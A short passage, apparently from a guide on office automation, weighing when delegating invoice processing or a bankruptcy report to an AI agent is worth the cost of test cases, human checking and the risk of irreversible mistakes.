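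The office shouldn't delegate at all if it gets only ten invoices a month, because preparing even 20 golden cases would take nearly seven hours, while typing the invoices would take 80 minutes. The office also shouldn't let an agent act alone when a mistake would be very expensive and impossible to reverse, and no check can find it in time. An agent could still draft the bankruptcy report, but if an analyst would have to repeat the whole investigation to check the draft, the analyst might as well write the report.
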